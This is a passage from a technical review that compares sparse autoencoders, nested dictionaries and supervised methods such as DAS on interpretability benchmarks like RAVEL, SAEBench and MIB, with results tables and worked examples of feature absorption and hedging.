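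The probes have less freedom, but they rank each latent by itself, so they can miss a group of latents that matter only jointly. A probe that has learned a cue that only correlates with the concept will also rank the wrong latents highly. The 2024 paper checked the ranking by having a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, discard latents that looked unrelated to the concept. Scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81 for SCR and 0.88 for TPP, and SAEBench dropped the filter to save cost and avoid the language model's biases. The agreement suggests that most of the latents ranked highly do look related to the concept, but it does not show that the ranking finds all such latents.

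The most direct way to separate the dictionary's contribution from the mask's is to train the same mask on something other than a dictionary. Chaudhary and Geiger trained it on the raw entries of the activation, which have no reconstruction error. A dictionary has to score higher than these raw entries before the edit can be attributed to its training loss.

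## Attribute patching tests of dictionaries against supervised subspaces

In most attribute-patching tests so far, sparse dictionaries separate attributes about as well as the raw entries of the activation, and clearly worse than the subspaces DAS finds using labels. The gap between a dictionary and DAS roughly indicates how much a better training loss could improve the dictionary. The gap's apparent size depends on the model, the task and the useless edit chosen as the zero point.

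### Llama2-7B: the original RAVEL comparison

Huang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which part of an activation to copy from one entity to another. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the directions along which activations vary most. For both PCA and their SAE, a linear classifier then picks the components that predict the attribute. An adversarial probe searches for a subspace whose removal leaves a linear classifier unable to predict the attribute. A mask selects raw entries of the activation and, like DAS, is trained on the results of edits. The multi-task versions of the mask and DAS are also trained to leave the other attributes unchanged.

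The table gives averages over the five entity types. Cause and isolate scores are for entities held out from training.

| Method | Cause | Isolate | Disentangle, new entities | Disentangle, new prompt wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.531 | 0.258 | 0.395 | 0.391 |
| SAE | 0.292 | 0.679 | 0.486 | 0.468 |
| Adversarial probe | 0.383 | 0.594 | 0.488 | 0.509 |
| Mask on raw entries | 0.433 | 0.610 | 0.522 | 0.498 |
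| Multi-task mask | 0.468 | 0.607 | 0.537 | 0.539 |
| DAS | 0.477 | 0.652 | 0.565 | 0.573 |
| Multi-task DAS | 0.325 | 0.878 | 0.601 | 0.656 |

The SAE scores just under 0.5, the usual score of an edit that does nothing. Its averages combine very different edits. For a city's language, the cause score was 0.050 and the isolate score 0.918, so the edit hardly did anything. For a city's country, the scores were 0.700 and 0.404, so the edit also transferred much of the other information about the city. Huang and colleagues tuned the number of selected latents separately for each attribute, but no setting reliably changed either of these two attributes while leaving the others alone.

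This is weak evidence against dictionaries in general. The SAE had 16,384 latents and was trained on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences per entity type, far less text than was used for the dictionaries in SAEBench. The linear classifier may also have picked latents that predict an attribute without controlling it.

Even without a dictionary, prediction accuracy was a poor guide to control over the model's output. A linear probe at layer 7 identified the continent of unseen cities with 96% accuracy, but copying the source's activations in the adversarial probe's continent subspace at layer 16 made the model output the source's continent only 21% of the time.

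Multi-task DAS leads because of its higher isolate score. On cities, plain DAS had a cause score of 0.730 and an isolate score of 0.513, while the multi-task version scored 0.571 and 0.898. On unseen verbs, however, multi-task DAS scored 0.088 and 0.902, which means the edit did almost nothing. This is unsurprising because nearly every verb has its own definition and past tense, and training on other verbs doesn't reveal them.

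Some of the shortfall from a perfect score is probably due to Llama2-7B itself, because all five supervised methods, despite their different training objectives, had trouble separating a city's country from its language and its latitude from its longitude. They could, however, separate language from continent.

### GPT-2 small: two end-to-end dictionaries among four

Chaudhary and Geiger ran the most direct early test that includes a different training loss. They used four public SAEs. Two came from Braun and colleagues, one trained purely end-to-end and the other with downstream terms. The other two, a TopK SAE from OpenAI and a penalty-trained SAE from Joseph Bloom, were trained to reconstruct the activation. The task was to change a city's country without changing its continent, or the reverse. In every case they trained a mask to select what to swap, and for DAS they trained the rotation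 and the mask together.

| Disentangle score | Layer 1, country | Layer 1, continent | Layer 5, country | Layer 5, continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Raw entries | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| TopK SAE | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Penalty-trained SAE | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| End-to-end | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| End-to-end with downstream terms | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

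Neither end-to-end dictionary scored as high as the raw entries. Only the TopK SAE scored about as high, and with 320 test edits per attribute, differences of 0.03 are too small to rank the TopK SAE against the raw entries.

The raw entries may have scored about 0.72 without separating country from continent at all. To change the country at layer 1, the mask swapped 89% of the entries. The country changed as intended 96% of the time, but the continent answer stayed correct only 46% of the time. To change the continent, the mask swapped only 12% of the entries. The continent then matched the source's 48% of the time, and the country stayed the same 97% of the time.

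If 46% of the city pairs shared a continent, a full swap for the country and an edit that changes nothing for the continent would produce almost the same numbers, with a score of 0.73 each. This is an inference from the scores and mask sizes, but it fits both closely. The baseline for a dictionary on this data would be about 0.73 instead of 0.5, and DAS would be the only method in the table that clearly separates the two attributes.

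The same reasoning casts doubt on the low scores of the end-to-end dictionaries. About 84% of the country answers survive their reconstructions at layer 5. Swapping every latent should therefore produce the source's country about 84% of the time and leave the continent correct about 39% of the time (0.46 × 0.84), for a score of roughly 0.61. The learned masks scored 0.44. A mask that does worse than swapping everything has probably trained badly, so the dictionaries alone can't explain the low scores.

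At layer 1, the model answered 1% of the prompts for country edits correctly when it ran on plain reconstructions from the version with downstream terms. Yet after the masked swap, it gave the source's country 86% of the time. This discrepancy makes the dictionary's layer 1 scores hard to interpret, and Chaudhary and Geiger do not explain it.

One result favours the end-to-end loss. At layer 5, the model kept most of its knowledge of countries with the two end-to-end dictionaries, even though their squared reconstruction errors were around 2,400, compared with 937 for the penalty-trained SAE and 644 for the TopK SAE. Chaudhary and Geiger call this weak evidence that the loss helps preserve the model's capabilities. This result does not directly test whether country and continent occupy separate latents.

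The four dictionaries also came from three different sources, so they differed in more than their training loss. The TopK and penalty-trained SAEs were both trained to reconstruct the activation, but they differ by about 0.3 at layer 1. No gap between an end-to-end dictionary and one trained for reconstruction is much larger than that.

### Gemma-2-2B: the distance to the supervised reference

On larger models, reconstruction is less of an obstacle. Karvonen and colleagues set SAEBench's supervised reference, DAS with a learned mask, at 0.87 on Gemma-2-2B. The public dictionary that Chanin measured at 0.706 belongs to Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Counting from 0.5, it covers

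(0.706 − 0.5) / (0.87 − 0.5) = 0.206 / 0.37 ≈ 56%

of the distance. The remaining gap is 0.164.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the supervised reference for ten epochs and the dictionary's mask for two, because the reference had more to learn. A full rotation of Gemma-2-2B's activations, which have 2,304 entries, contains about 5.3 million numbers, while the mask for this dictionary has about 65,000. They judged by inspection when the reference had converged. A dictionary's mask might also improve with eight more epochs, which would narrow the gap without any change to the dictionary.

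The percentage is also sensitive to the zero point. With the idle edit at 0.55, the dictionary would cover 49% of the distance.

Chaudhary and Geiger point out that an SAE could in principle match the DAS reference, because DAS finds linear subspaces and an SAE whose latents spanned the same subspaces would do equally well. It doesn't follow that any unsupervised loss would favour those latents.

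### MIB and its shared task

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, compared the same families of method on newer models and more tasks. Its SAEs came from Gemma Scope and from Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama-3.1-8B. The dictionaries in both collections were trained to reconstruct activations, so the benchmark measures the gap for that objective only. In its version of RAVEL, half the prompts ask about the attribute the intervention is meant to change and half ask about another attribute, so plain accuracy is the average of a cause score and an isolate score.

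*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later open competition on the benchmark. Only one team entered the part on locating variables, and it submitted two extensions of DAS and no dictionary. The simpler method passes the rotated activation through a non-linear function (tanh), and the other adds a small neural network during training.

The scores below are for the best layer.

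| RAVEL accuracy | Gemma-2-2B: continent | Country | Language | Llama-3.1-8B: continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS with tanh | – | – | – | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| DAS | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Mask on raw entries | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Mask on SAE latents | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Mask on PCA components | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
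| Whole activation | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

The SAE latents do better than the raw entries by 0.01 in two columns and worse in the other four, once by 0.09. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons (their word for the raw entries) for locating a variable.

Averaged over the three attributes, the SAE scores 0.62 on both models, while DAS scores 0.74 on Gemma and 0.72 on Llama. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, the SAE's gain is 51% of DAS's on Gemma and 54% on Llama, close to the 56% from SAEBench. But copying the whole activation already scores 0.58 on Gemma and 0.57 on Llama without separating anything. Measured from those scores, the SAE's gain is only 26% of DAS's on Gemma and 31% on Llama. This second comparison is a fairer test of disentanglement because it excludes the gain available without any separation.

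SAEs did worse on multiple-choice questions. The variable here is the position of the right answer in the list, and a correct edit makes the model choose the option at the position of the source's right answer. On simple questions about the colours of objects, the SAE scored 0.65 on Gemma, against 0.77 for the whole activation, 0.84 for masked raw entries and 0.93 for DAS. It also scored below the whole activation on Llama, and on both models in a set of school science questions.

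The colour task has only 110 training examples, which is few for learning a mask over thousands of latents. But the science question task has 2,251, so scarce data can't be the whole explanation. The latents may not encode information about position, or the mask may not select the latents that do.

The arithmetic task gave no useful comparison. Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one in two-digit addition. On Gemma the SAE scored 0.44 and DAS 0.35, but they judged every result there to be at chance level, and the model may not contain such a variable.

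On Llama, the competition entry's tanh version averages 0.82 over the three RAVEL attributes, compared with 0.72 for plain DAS. The same SAE covers 54% of the distance from 0.5 to the plain DAS score but only 37% of the distance to the tanh score. Arad and colleagues caution that a non-linear method may be expressive enough to learn a variable that the model does not contain. Adding the small neural network brought no consistent further gain over the tanh version, so greater flexibility alone doesn't account for the improvement, but the tanh score is still a less secure target for dictionaries than the plain DAS score.

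### Regions in place of directions

Labels may not be necessary for most of this gain. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe activations by where they lie and not as sums of directions that apply everywhere. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers, divides the activation space into many regions. Each region k has a centre μₖ and a small set of local directions, the columns of a matrix Wₖ. An activation from that region is

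h = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

where z holds its coordinates along the local directions. Training maximises the probability that the mixture assigns to real activations:

loss = −log Σₖ πₖ N(h; μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ)

Here πₖ is the overall weight of region k, N is a Gaussian density, and Ψ is the variance of the noise in each entry. This loss has no sparsity penalty. An activation usually belongs mainly to one region, so a centre and an offset describe most of the activation.

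A learned mask selects which centres and local directions to swap to edit an attribute, just as it selects latents from an SAE. Suppose Paris lies in a region of European cities and Tokyo in a region of Asian ones. Swapping their region memberships while keeping Paris's offset would move Paris toward the Asian cities and preserve some of its individual detail.

On MIB's tasks, the method beat SAEs in all eight comparisons, by between 0.04 and 0.15. For continents, it also scored slightly higher than DAS, with 0.857 against 0.842 on Gemma and 0.816 against 0.811 on Llama. Averaged over the three city attributes, it closed about two thirds of the gap between the SAE and DAS on Gemma and about nine tenths on Llama. It did less well on the multiple-choice pointer, where it scored 0.802 and 0.705 against 0.920 and 0.917 for DAS.

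Shafran and colleagues also ran a test on Gemma with the mask limited to the centres. The scores for city attributes barely changed, but the multiple-choice score fell from 0.80 to 0.39. The region therefore carries nearly all the useful information for cities, while the position of an answer depends on variation within a region.

A difference in training data seriously weakens the comparison with SAEs. Shafran and colleagues trained the mixture on the benchmark's own training prompts but took the SAE scores from Mueller and colleagues, whose dictionaries were trained on general text. A mixture trained mostly on prompts about cities can devote its regions to kinds of city, while a general dictionary has to spread its latents over all the topics in general text. The result shows that an unsupervised method can come close to DAS, but not how much of the improvement over SAEs comes from the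 regions and how much from the training data.

The steering experiment is better matched, because there the mixtures also learned from general text: 100 million activations from the Pile, a large public collection of documents. To steer, Shafran and colleagues moved the activation part of the way toward a centre:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αμₖ

For SAEs, they added a multiple of a latent's decoder direction. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B continued the words "I think that" at 15 steering strengths, and a language model rated each continuation for fluency and for the presence of the concept. The centres' median score was roughly double the SAEs' on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at one of the two Llama layers. The centres also beat difference-in-means directions in most settings. Prompting and ReFT-r1, a supervised method that learns a steering direction from labelled examples, scored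 higher than the centres.

Even here the methods steered toward different concepts, and the judge rated each text against the description of its own centre or latent. A description of films in general may be easier to match than one of a narrow grammatical pattern, so some of the advantage could come from the concepts. However, using 32,000 regions instead of 1,000 brought no consistent gain, although the additional regions tend to be narrower.

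### The task on which SAEs kept up

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about SAEs in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. They described each sentence by three attributes: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. Some SAEs trained on such sentences worked about as well as a supervised dictionary for editing these attributes.

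The best results came from TopK SAEs and Gated SAEs, which use one mechanism to determine whether a latent fires and another to set its value. Both are still trained for reconstruction, so their success is not evidence for a different training objective.

The task is narrower than RAVEL. It has only three attributes and a fixed set of sentence patterns, so a task-trained SAE can devote all its latents to a few distinctions. Some of the attributes are also represented in different parts of the model. On the same task, Mueller and colleagues found they could assign the position of the repeated name to three attention heads (parallel units within an attention sublayer) and its identity to a fourth. In RAVEL, a city's country and continent have to be separated within a single activation.

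The supervised comparison is weaker as well. Makelov and colleagues did not use DAS. They computed one vector for each value of each attribute:

u(Mary) = mean(a | the answer is Mary) − mean(a)

where a is the output of an attention head. An activation is then approximately the overall mean plus three such vectors. To change the answer from Mary to Alex, one subtracts u(Mary) and adds u(Alex). This is close to a difference-in-means edit and involves no training on the results of edits, so matching these vectors is an easier test than matching DAS.

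The two kinds of test limit the edit differently, so an SAE could do well on one and poorly on the other. Makelov and colleagues allow an SAE only a sparse edit, patching the latents that contribute most to the activation, regardless of what those latents appear to mean. The supervised edit replaces one vector with another. SAEBench's mask can include any number of latents, but it must select the same ones for every pair of cities.

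MIB includes the same naming task, but Mueller and colleagues ran no SAE on it. They measured the squared error in predicting the strength of the model's preference for one name after an edit, so lower is better. For the position of the repeated name, DAS scored 2.20 and masked raw entries 2.22, which leaves little room for any dictionary to improve on the raw entries. The difference was larger for the name's identity, where DAS scored 2.08 and masked raw entries 2.35. Neither study compares an SAE with DAS on this task, so it is unclear whether the task-trained SAEs would still look competitive against this stronger reference.

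## Nested and flat dictionaries trained on the same data

Nested dictionaries do better than flat ones trained on the same data on most disentanglement tests when few latents fire on each token. The advantage shrinks as more latents fire, and a later comparison at high L0 found no clear advantage on RAVEL. Most of the evidence comes from SAEBench, which avoids the differences in training data that complicated many attribute-patching comparisons.

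### The suite as a controlled experiment

Karvonen and colleagues trained seven types of SAE on the residual stream of two models, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. For each type and model, they used three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target values of L0 (20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640), which makes 252 combinations in total. Every SAE had the same training data, batch size and learning rate.

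| Type | What SAEBench says it changes | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (Original design) | Penalises the sum of the latent values |
| TopK | Activation function | Keeps a fixed number of latents on each token |
| BatchTopK | Activation function | Keeps a fixed number per batch, so the count varies between tokens |
| JumpReLU | Activation function | Learns a separate firing threshold for each latent |
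| Gated | Network structure | Decides separately whether a latent fires and how strongly |
| P-anneal | Loss | Changes the shape of the sparsity penalty during training |
| Nested BatchTopK | Loss | Adds a reconstruction error for each prefix of the dictionary |

Only the last two types count as changes to the loss, and P-anneal changes only the sparsity penalty. Only the nested type must also reconstruct the activation from part of its dictionary. Its exact flat counterpart is the BatchTopK SAE. The suite has no end-to-end dictionaries or transcoders, so it doesn't test their losses under the same conditions.

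Since Karvonen and colleagues report "over 200" SAEs for 252 combinations, they probably trained most combinations only once. A small difference between two types at a single width and L0 could therefore be due to random starting weights. A difference that holds across a range of L0 is better evidence that the types differ.

### Absorption and the nested loss

Nesting should make edits cleaner mainly because it counters feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. Bussmann and colleagues found an example in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words in general, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a latent specific to that name fired instead.

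Absorption can interfere with an edit. Suppose a latent for European cities does not activate on Paris because the dictionary's Paris latent already includes the European direction. Swapping the European latent then fails to change Paris's continent, while swapping the Paris latent changes the continent along with the language and everything else that latent encodes.

A two-latent dictionary shows why a flat loss encourages this. Let "female" be the parent direction and "Lily" the child direction, two unit vectors at right angles. The parent can occur alone, but the child always occurs with the parent. In both codes below, latent 1 has the parent direction and fires when the parent occurs alone. The codes differ when the input is parent plus child.

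| Input: parent plus child | Separate code | Absorbed code |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 (parent) | Fires | Silent |
| Latent 2 | Fires, with the child direction | Fires, with the combined direction |
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Squared error, both latents | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error, latent 1 alone | 1 | 2 |

Both codes reconstruct the input perfectly, so under a flat loss they differ only in sparsity. With a sparsity coefficient of λ = 0.1, and ignoring the shrinkage it causes, the penalty is 0.20 for the separate code and 0.14 for the absorbed code, whose one active latent has the value √2 along a unit direction. A TopK rule creates a similar incentive because the absorbed code leaves room for another active latent.

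A prefix that contains only latent 1 adds its own squared error to the total. If latent 1 fires, the prefix misses only the child direction and the error is 1. If latent 1 doesn't fire, the prefix misses both directions and the error is 2. The totals become 1.20 for the separate code and 2.14 for the absorbed one, so the absorbed code no longer has the lower total.

This works only if a prefix ends between the parent and child latents. Otherwise, every prefix contains both or neither, and the nested objective adds no penalty for absorption. The number and spacing of the prefixes should therefore affect absorption, which can still occur among a nested dictionary's later latents.

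Bussmann and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data with a known hierarchy of 20 features, using a flat and a nested SAE with 20 latents each. In the flat SAE, parent latents did not fire when one of their children was active. In the nested SAE they did fire, and the latents recovered the true directions with little overlap. In the children's-story model, a nested dictionary with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue and a general latent for female names that still fired on both.

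### What a short prefix can blend

The toy example assumes that latent 1 keeps the pure parent direction, but training with a short prefix can also pull it away from that direction. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with fewer latents than underlying features merges features that tend to occur together. They call this feature hedging and attribute it to the reconstruction loss. It gets worse as the SAE gets narrower, and the first prefix of a nested dictionary is a very narrow SAE.

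Suppose "Lily" occurs on 30% of the inputs that contain "female". Let latent 1 fire with the value 1 on all of them, and let its direction be the parent plus a times the child. The average error of the one-latent prefix is

0.7a² + 0.3(1 − a)²

The first term is the error when the parent occurs alone, and the second is the error when the child is present. The prefix's error is 0.30 with a pure parent direction (a = 0) and lowest, at 0.21, when latent 1 contains 30% of the child (a = 0.3). Increasing that latent in an edit would then add some "Lily" to every female word.

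The full dictionary's loss penalises blending. When the child is present, latent 2 can supply the missing part. When it is absent, latent 2 can't subtract the unwanted part, because latent values are never negative, which leaves an average error of 0.7a². Minimising the two errors together gives a = 0.18, so the full dictionary's loss reduces the blending but doesn't remove it.

This only happens if training updates the earlier latents using the longer prefix's error. The LessWrong post *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, which releases nested SAEs for several Gemma models, gives the same reason for letting gradients pass between the levels. Hedging and absorption pull the encoder in opposite directions, so they partly offset each other. When Bussmann and colleagues blocked the gradients, absorption improved at low L0, but scores for loss recovered, SCR and sparse probing (a test of how well one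 or a few latents predict a labelled concept) got worse. More hedging in the early latents would explain this, although they did not measure hedging directly.

Chanin raised a related doubt in a comment on Karvonen and colleagues' online announcement of SAEBench. The argument for nesting assumes that a narrow SAE reconstructs parent features perfectly, and Chanin concluded that this assumption seems to be wrong. *Feature Hedging* proposes an improved nested variant and suggests that hedging may be a core reason SAEs keep performing worse than supervised methods.

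### Scores at 65,000 latents

SAEBench measures absorption with the first letters of words. A linear probe learns the direction p that represents, for example, "starts with S" in the model's activations. The evaluator finds the latent that best predicts the letter and adds further latents if each clearly improves the prediction. These are the main latents for that letter. On each token, latent i contributes zᵢ(dᵢ · p) along the probe direction, and the score is

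absorption = O / (O + M)

where M is the total contribution of the main latents and O that of other latents that point the same way. If the main latent for S contributes 0.2 on the word "short" and a latent specific to "short" contributes 0.6, the score for that word is 0.75. The score is 0 if the main latents account for the whole of the letter's direction. The final figure is an average over all the words that the probe classifies correctly.

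At an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues measured absorption of 0.05 for the nested SAE and 0.49 for the flat BatchTopK SAE. The nested SAE needed one latent per letter on average and the flat one needed three. Both had 65,536 latents, and the nested one had prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

Latents in the nested dictionaries also overlap less. Bussmann and colleagues trained a second, smaller SAE on the decoder directions to test how well a few shared components could reconstruct them. At 36,864 latents, the shared components explained 55% of the variance in the flat dictionary's directions and 42% in the nested dictionary's.

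Nesting makes reconstruction slightly worse and training longer. At an L0 of 40, the nested SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations and the flat one explained 72%. Training with five prefixes took about 50% longer. Inserting either dictionary's reconstructions into the model harmed its predictions about equally, at least at higher L0, so most of what the nested SAE fails to reconstruct may matter little to later layers.

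Karvonen and colleagues found that the nested type scored highest of the seven types on the editing tests RAVEL, SCR and TPP when L0 was between 40 and 200. It also led on absorption and sparse probing. It led on RAVEL even though its reconstruction was worse, which is a handicap on that test. The paper plots these results and states only one margin in words, 30–40%, mainly for SCR and absorption, so it is hard to tell how large the RAVEL gain is. The RAVEL result still matters more than this uncertainty would suggest, because Chanin's later audit found SCR and TPP unreliable.

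ReLU SAEs had the lowest scores on RAVEL, SCR, TPP and absorption. Among SAEs that improved on the original ReLU design, the choice of activation function mattered less. Karvonen and colleagues say in their March 2025 update that TopK, BatchTopK, P-anneal, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs are often hard to tell apart on the benchmark. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK reconstructs best and the nested type comes fifth of seven, so reconstruction rankings are a poor guide to disentanglement rankings.

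A dictionary can have low absorption without representing general concepts any better. In the first version of the benchmark, ReLU SAEs seemed to absorb less than the other types, but after Karvonen and colleagues improved the training, the ReLU SAEs absorbed the most. They think that many latents in the earlier SAEs were dead, meaning that they never fired. A dead latent can't take over another latent's cases, so having fewer working latents can lower absorption.

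The best evidence that nesting itself causes the improvement comes from varying its strength, which Bussmann and colleagues did in dictionaries with 65,536 latents trained on 200 million tokens. In one variant, they weighted each reconstruction error by the number of new latents in its prefix, which puts most of the weight on the full dictionary. In another, they used three prefixes instead of the standard five. Both variants behaved more like the flat SAE, with less damage to the model's predictions but worse absorption and SCR. Using ten prefixes improved absorption slightly but clearly worsened loss recovered and scores on an automated interpretability test. The toy example predicts this pattern if more prefix boundaries separate more parents from their children.

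### Effects of L0, width and model size

The advantage of nesting depends on how many latents fire. Karvonen and colleagues found that the nested type was often no longer the best above an L0 of 200. They also found less absorption at higher L0, so nesting has less of it to correct. RAVEL and TPP scores rise with L0 for both flat and nested dictionaries, so a flat one can score higher on these two tests simply because more latents fire. SCR scores tend to be highest at moderate L0. Nesting is most useful at an L0 of 50 to 150, the range Karvonen and colleagues suggest as a compromise across all their tests, partly because lower L0 often makes latents easier for people to interpret.

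As width grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption got worse in every flat type of dictionary, and SCR fell in most. In the nested type, absorption rose only slightly and SCR generally improved. The nested advantage is therefore clearest at 65,000 latents and, according to the March 2025 update, may shrink or disappear in smaller dictionaries. The effects of width and training loss on SCR and absorption can't be separated, because much of the benefit of nesting comes from preventing the harm caused by extra width.

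Karvonen and colleagues suspect that SCR falls as flat dictionaries get wider because wide ones split or absorb general concepts. Deleting a fixed number of latents could be a simpler explanation, because twenty latents are about 0.5% of a dictionary with 4,000 latents but 0.03% of one with 65,000. However, when they varied the number of deletions, wider flat dictionaries generally still did worse, although ReLU was an exception.

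Too little training is unlikely to fully explain why the wider dictionaries did worse. All widths had the same 500 million tokens, so the wider ones may have needed more. But the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which had at least 4 billion tokens each, also did worse on absorption, SCR and TPP as their width rose from 16,000 to 1 million latents.

On Pythia-160M, nested SAEs had no SCR advantage. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the model, which probably represents professions, demographics and spelling less robustly than Gemma-2-2B does. A dictionary can't isolate a concept that the model barely represents. Bussmann and colleagues also found little difference between nested and other SAEs on a small model trained only on chess games. They tested how well the latents represented the state of the board, and the nested SAEs did somewhat worse at high L0. An L0 of 150 is already large for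 this model, whose activations have only 512 entries. These results don't settle whether nesting needs a larger model or just a richer hierarchy of concepts. Most of the published evidence for its advantage in editing comes from one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

### Reusing a small core of latents

The nested loss rewards early latents for reconstructing the activation, whether or not the model uses what they reconstruct. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, kept this loss but chose some of the early latents by their effect on the model's predictions. They trained a nested SAE on Gemma-2-2B, scored the latents in its shortest prefix, and carried the best ones into a new training run, repeating this for seven cycles.

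The score for latent i on one token is

|zᵢ (g · dᵢ)|

where g is the gradient of the model's next-token loss with respect to the activation. It estimates how much the loss would change if the latent's contribution were removed. For example, a latent with the value 2 along a direction where the gradient is 0.3 scores 0.6. A latent with the value 5 scores only 0.05 if the gradient along its direction is 0.01. Martin-Linares and Ling took the 99th percentile of each latent's scores over many tokens, and kept the smallest group of latents that made up 90% of the total.

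Martin-Linares and Ling carried only the encoder weights of these latents into the next cycle and kept them fixed. They reset the decoder and all other latents to random values. The final core was the 197 latents selected in both of the last two cycles, or 0.3% of a 65,536-latent dictionary. They then trained new nested SAEs around this core at all six SAEBench values of L0.

The new SAEs matched or improved on ordinary nested ones on several tests, with the clearest gains on absorption and RAVEL, but their automated interpretability scores fell sharply at the lowest L0 values. In the main version, the sparsity rule did not apply to the core, so up to 197 additional latents could fire on each token, which alone could raise RAVEL scores. A second version, which applied the usual limit to the whole dictionary, is the fairer comparison. Its results followed the same overall trends, so the additional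 latents are unlikely to explain most of the gain.

It is less clear that selecting the core latents by their effect on predictions caused the gain on RAVEL. In a control run, an SAE with a random core of the same size gradually stopped using that core, while the SAE with the distilled core kept using it. This shows that the distilled latents are useful for reconstruction. But the benchmarks compared the distilled-core SAE only with ordinary nested and flat SAEs, so a core chosen another way, such as by how often its latents fire, might have brought the same gain. Every run also still used the nested reconstruction loss, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about training on the model's output.

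### Cause and isolate scores over five training runs

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, report numbers that are missing from the SAEBench plots. As baselines for a new method, they trained flat and nested BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, five times each from different random seeds. They used SAEBench's RAVEL test and reported the best of a few L0 settings. The best L0 was 400 for the nested SAEs at every width, and 400, 800, 600 and 800 for the flat ones, from narrowest to widest.

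| Latents | Flat: cause | Isolate | Disentangle | Nested: cause | Isolate | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.692 | 0.767 | 0.729 | 0.695 | 0.767 | 0.731 |
| 65,000 | 0.712 | 0.777 | 0.745 | 0.704 | 0.771 | 0.737 |
| 131,000 | 0.720 | 0.782 | 0.751 | 0.713 | 0.764 | 0.739 |
| 524,000 | 0.719 | 0.776 | 0.748 | 0.708 | 0.778 | 0.743 |

The nested SAE's disentangle score is 0.002 higher at the smallest width, which is less than the variation between seeds. The flat SAE scores higher at the other three widths, by up to 0.012. The scores have standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.005 between seeds, so the gap at 131,000 latents is probably real. But some of it may come from L0, since the flat SAEs at that width had 600 active latents and the nested ones 400. With 65,000 latents and an L0 of 400 for both, the flat SAEs averaged 0.740 and the nested ones 0.737, which is too close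 to tell them apart.

L0 and width had effects at least as large as this. Raising L0 from 200 to 400 improved the nested SAE's score by 0.013 at 16,000 latents and by 0.009 at 524,000, but made no difference at 131,000. With L0 fixed at 400, increasing the width from 16,000 to 524,000 latents improved the nested SAE's score by 0.012.

These results are compatible with those from SAEBench. All the selected L0 values are above 200, where Karvonen and colleagues had found that nesting often brings no advantage. The nested SAEs were also only weakly nested, with at most three prefixes of 4,096 latents, 16,384 latents and the full width. At 524,000 latents, about 97% of the dictionary lies beyond the second prefix, and nothing in the loss prevents those latents from absorbing one another's cases.

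Vafaii and colleagues also trained on 50 million tokens, a tenth of SAEBench's amount. This is probably a minor issue, because Karvonen and colleagues found that TopK and ReLU SAEs reached most of their final performance on many tests by that point. More importantly, Vafaii and colleagues first whitened the activations, rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance. Squared error then counts a mistake in a direction that originally varied little as heavily as one in a direction that varied a lot. This changes what the SAEs are trained to reconstruct well, but it applies to both the flat and nested SAEs.

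### A larger gain from inference and optimisation

The new method, BeFOND, beat both baselines by much more than the baselines differed from each other. Its disentangle score, averaged over three seeds, was 0.786 at 16,000 latents and 0.827 at 524,000. At the larger width, its cause score was 0.800 and its isolate score was 0.854, both about 0.08 above the flat SAE's. If SAEBench's supervised reference of 0.87 carries over to this setting, BeFOND at this width covers 88% of the distance from 0.5 to that reference, compared with 67% for the flat SAE.

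BeFOND still reconstructs the activation, but it treats each latent as a switch that is either on or off and infers the probability that it is on. In simplified form, its loss is

expected squared error + β Σ KL(rᵢ, πᵢ)

where rᵢ is the inferred probability for latent i on this token, πᵢ is how often the latent is usually on, and β sets the strength of the second term. That term makes rare latents expensive to use. When the model is certain that a latent is on, the cost before multiplying by β is ln(1/πᵢ), or 4.6 for a latent that is on 1% of the time and 0.7 for one that is on half the time.

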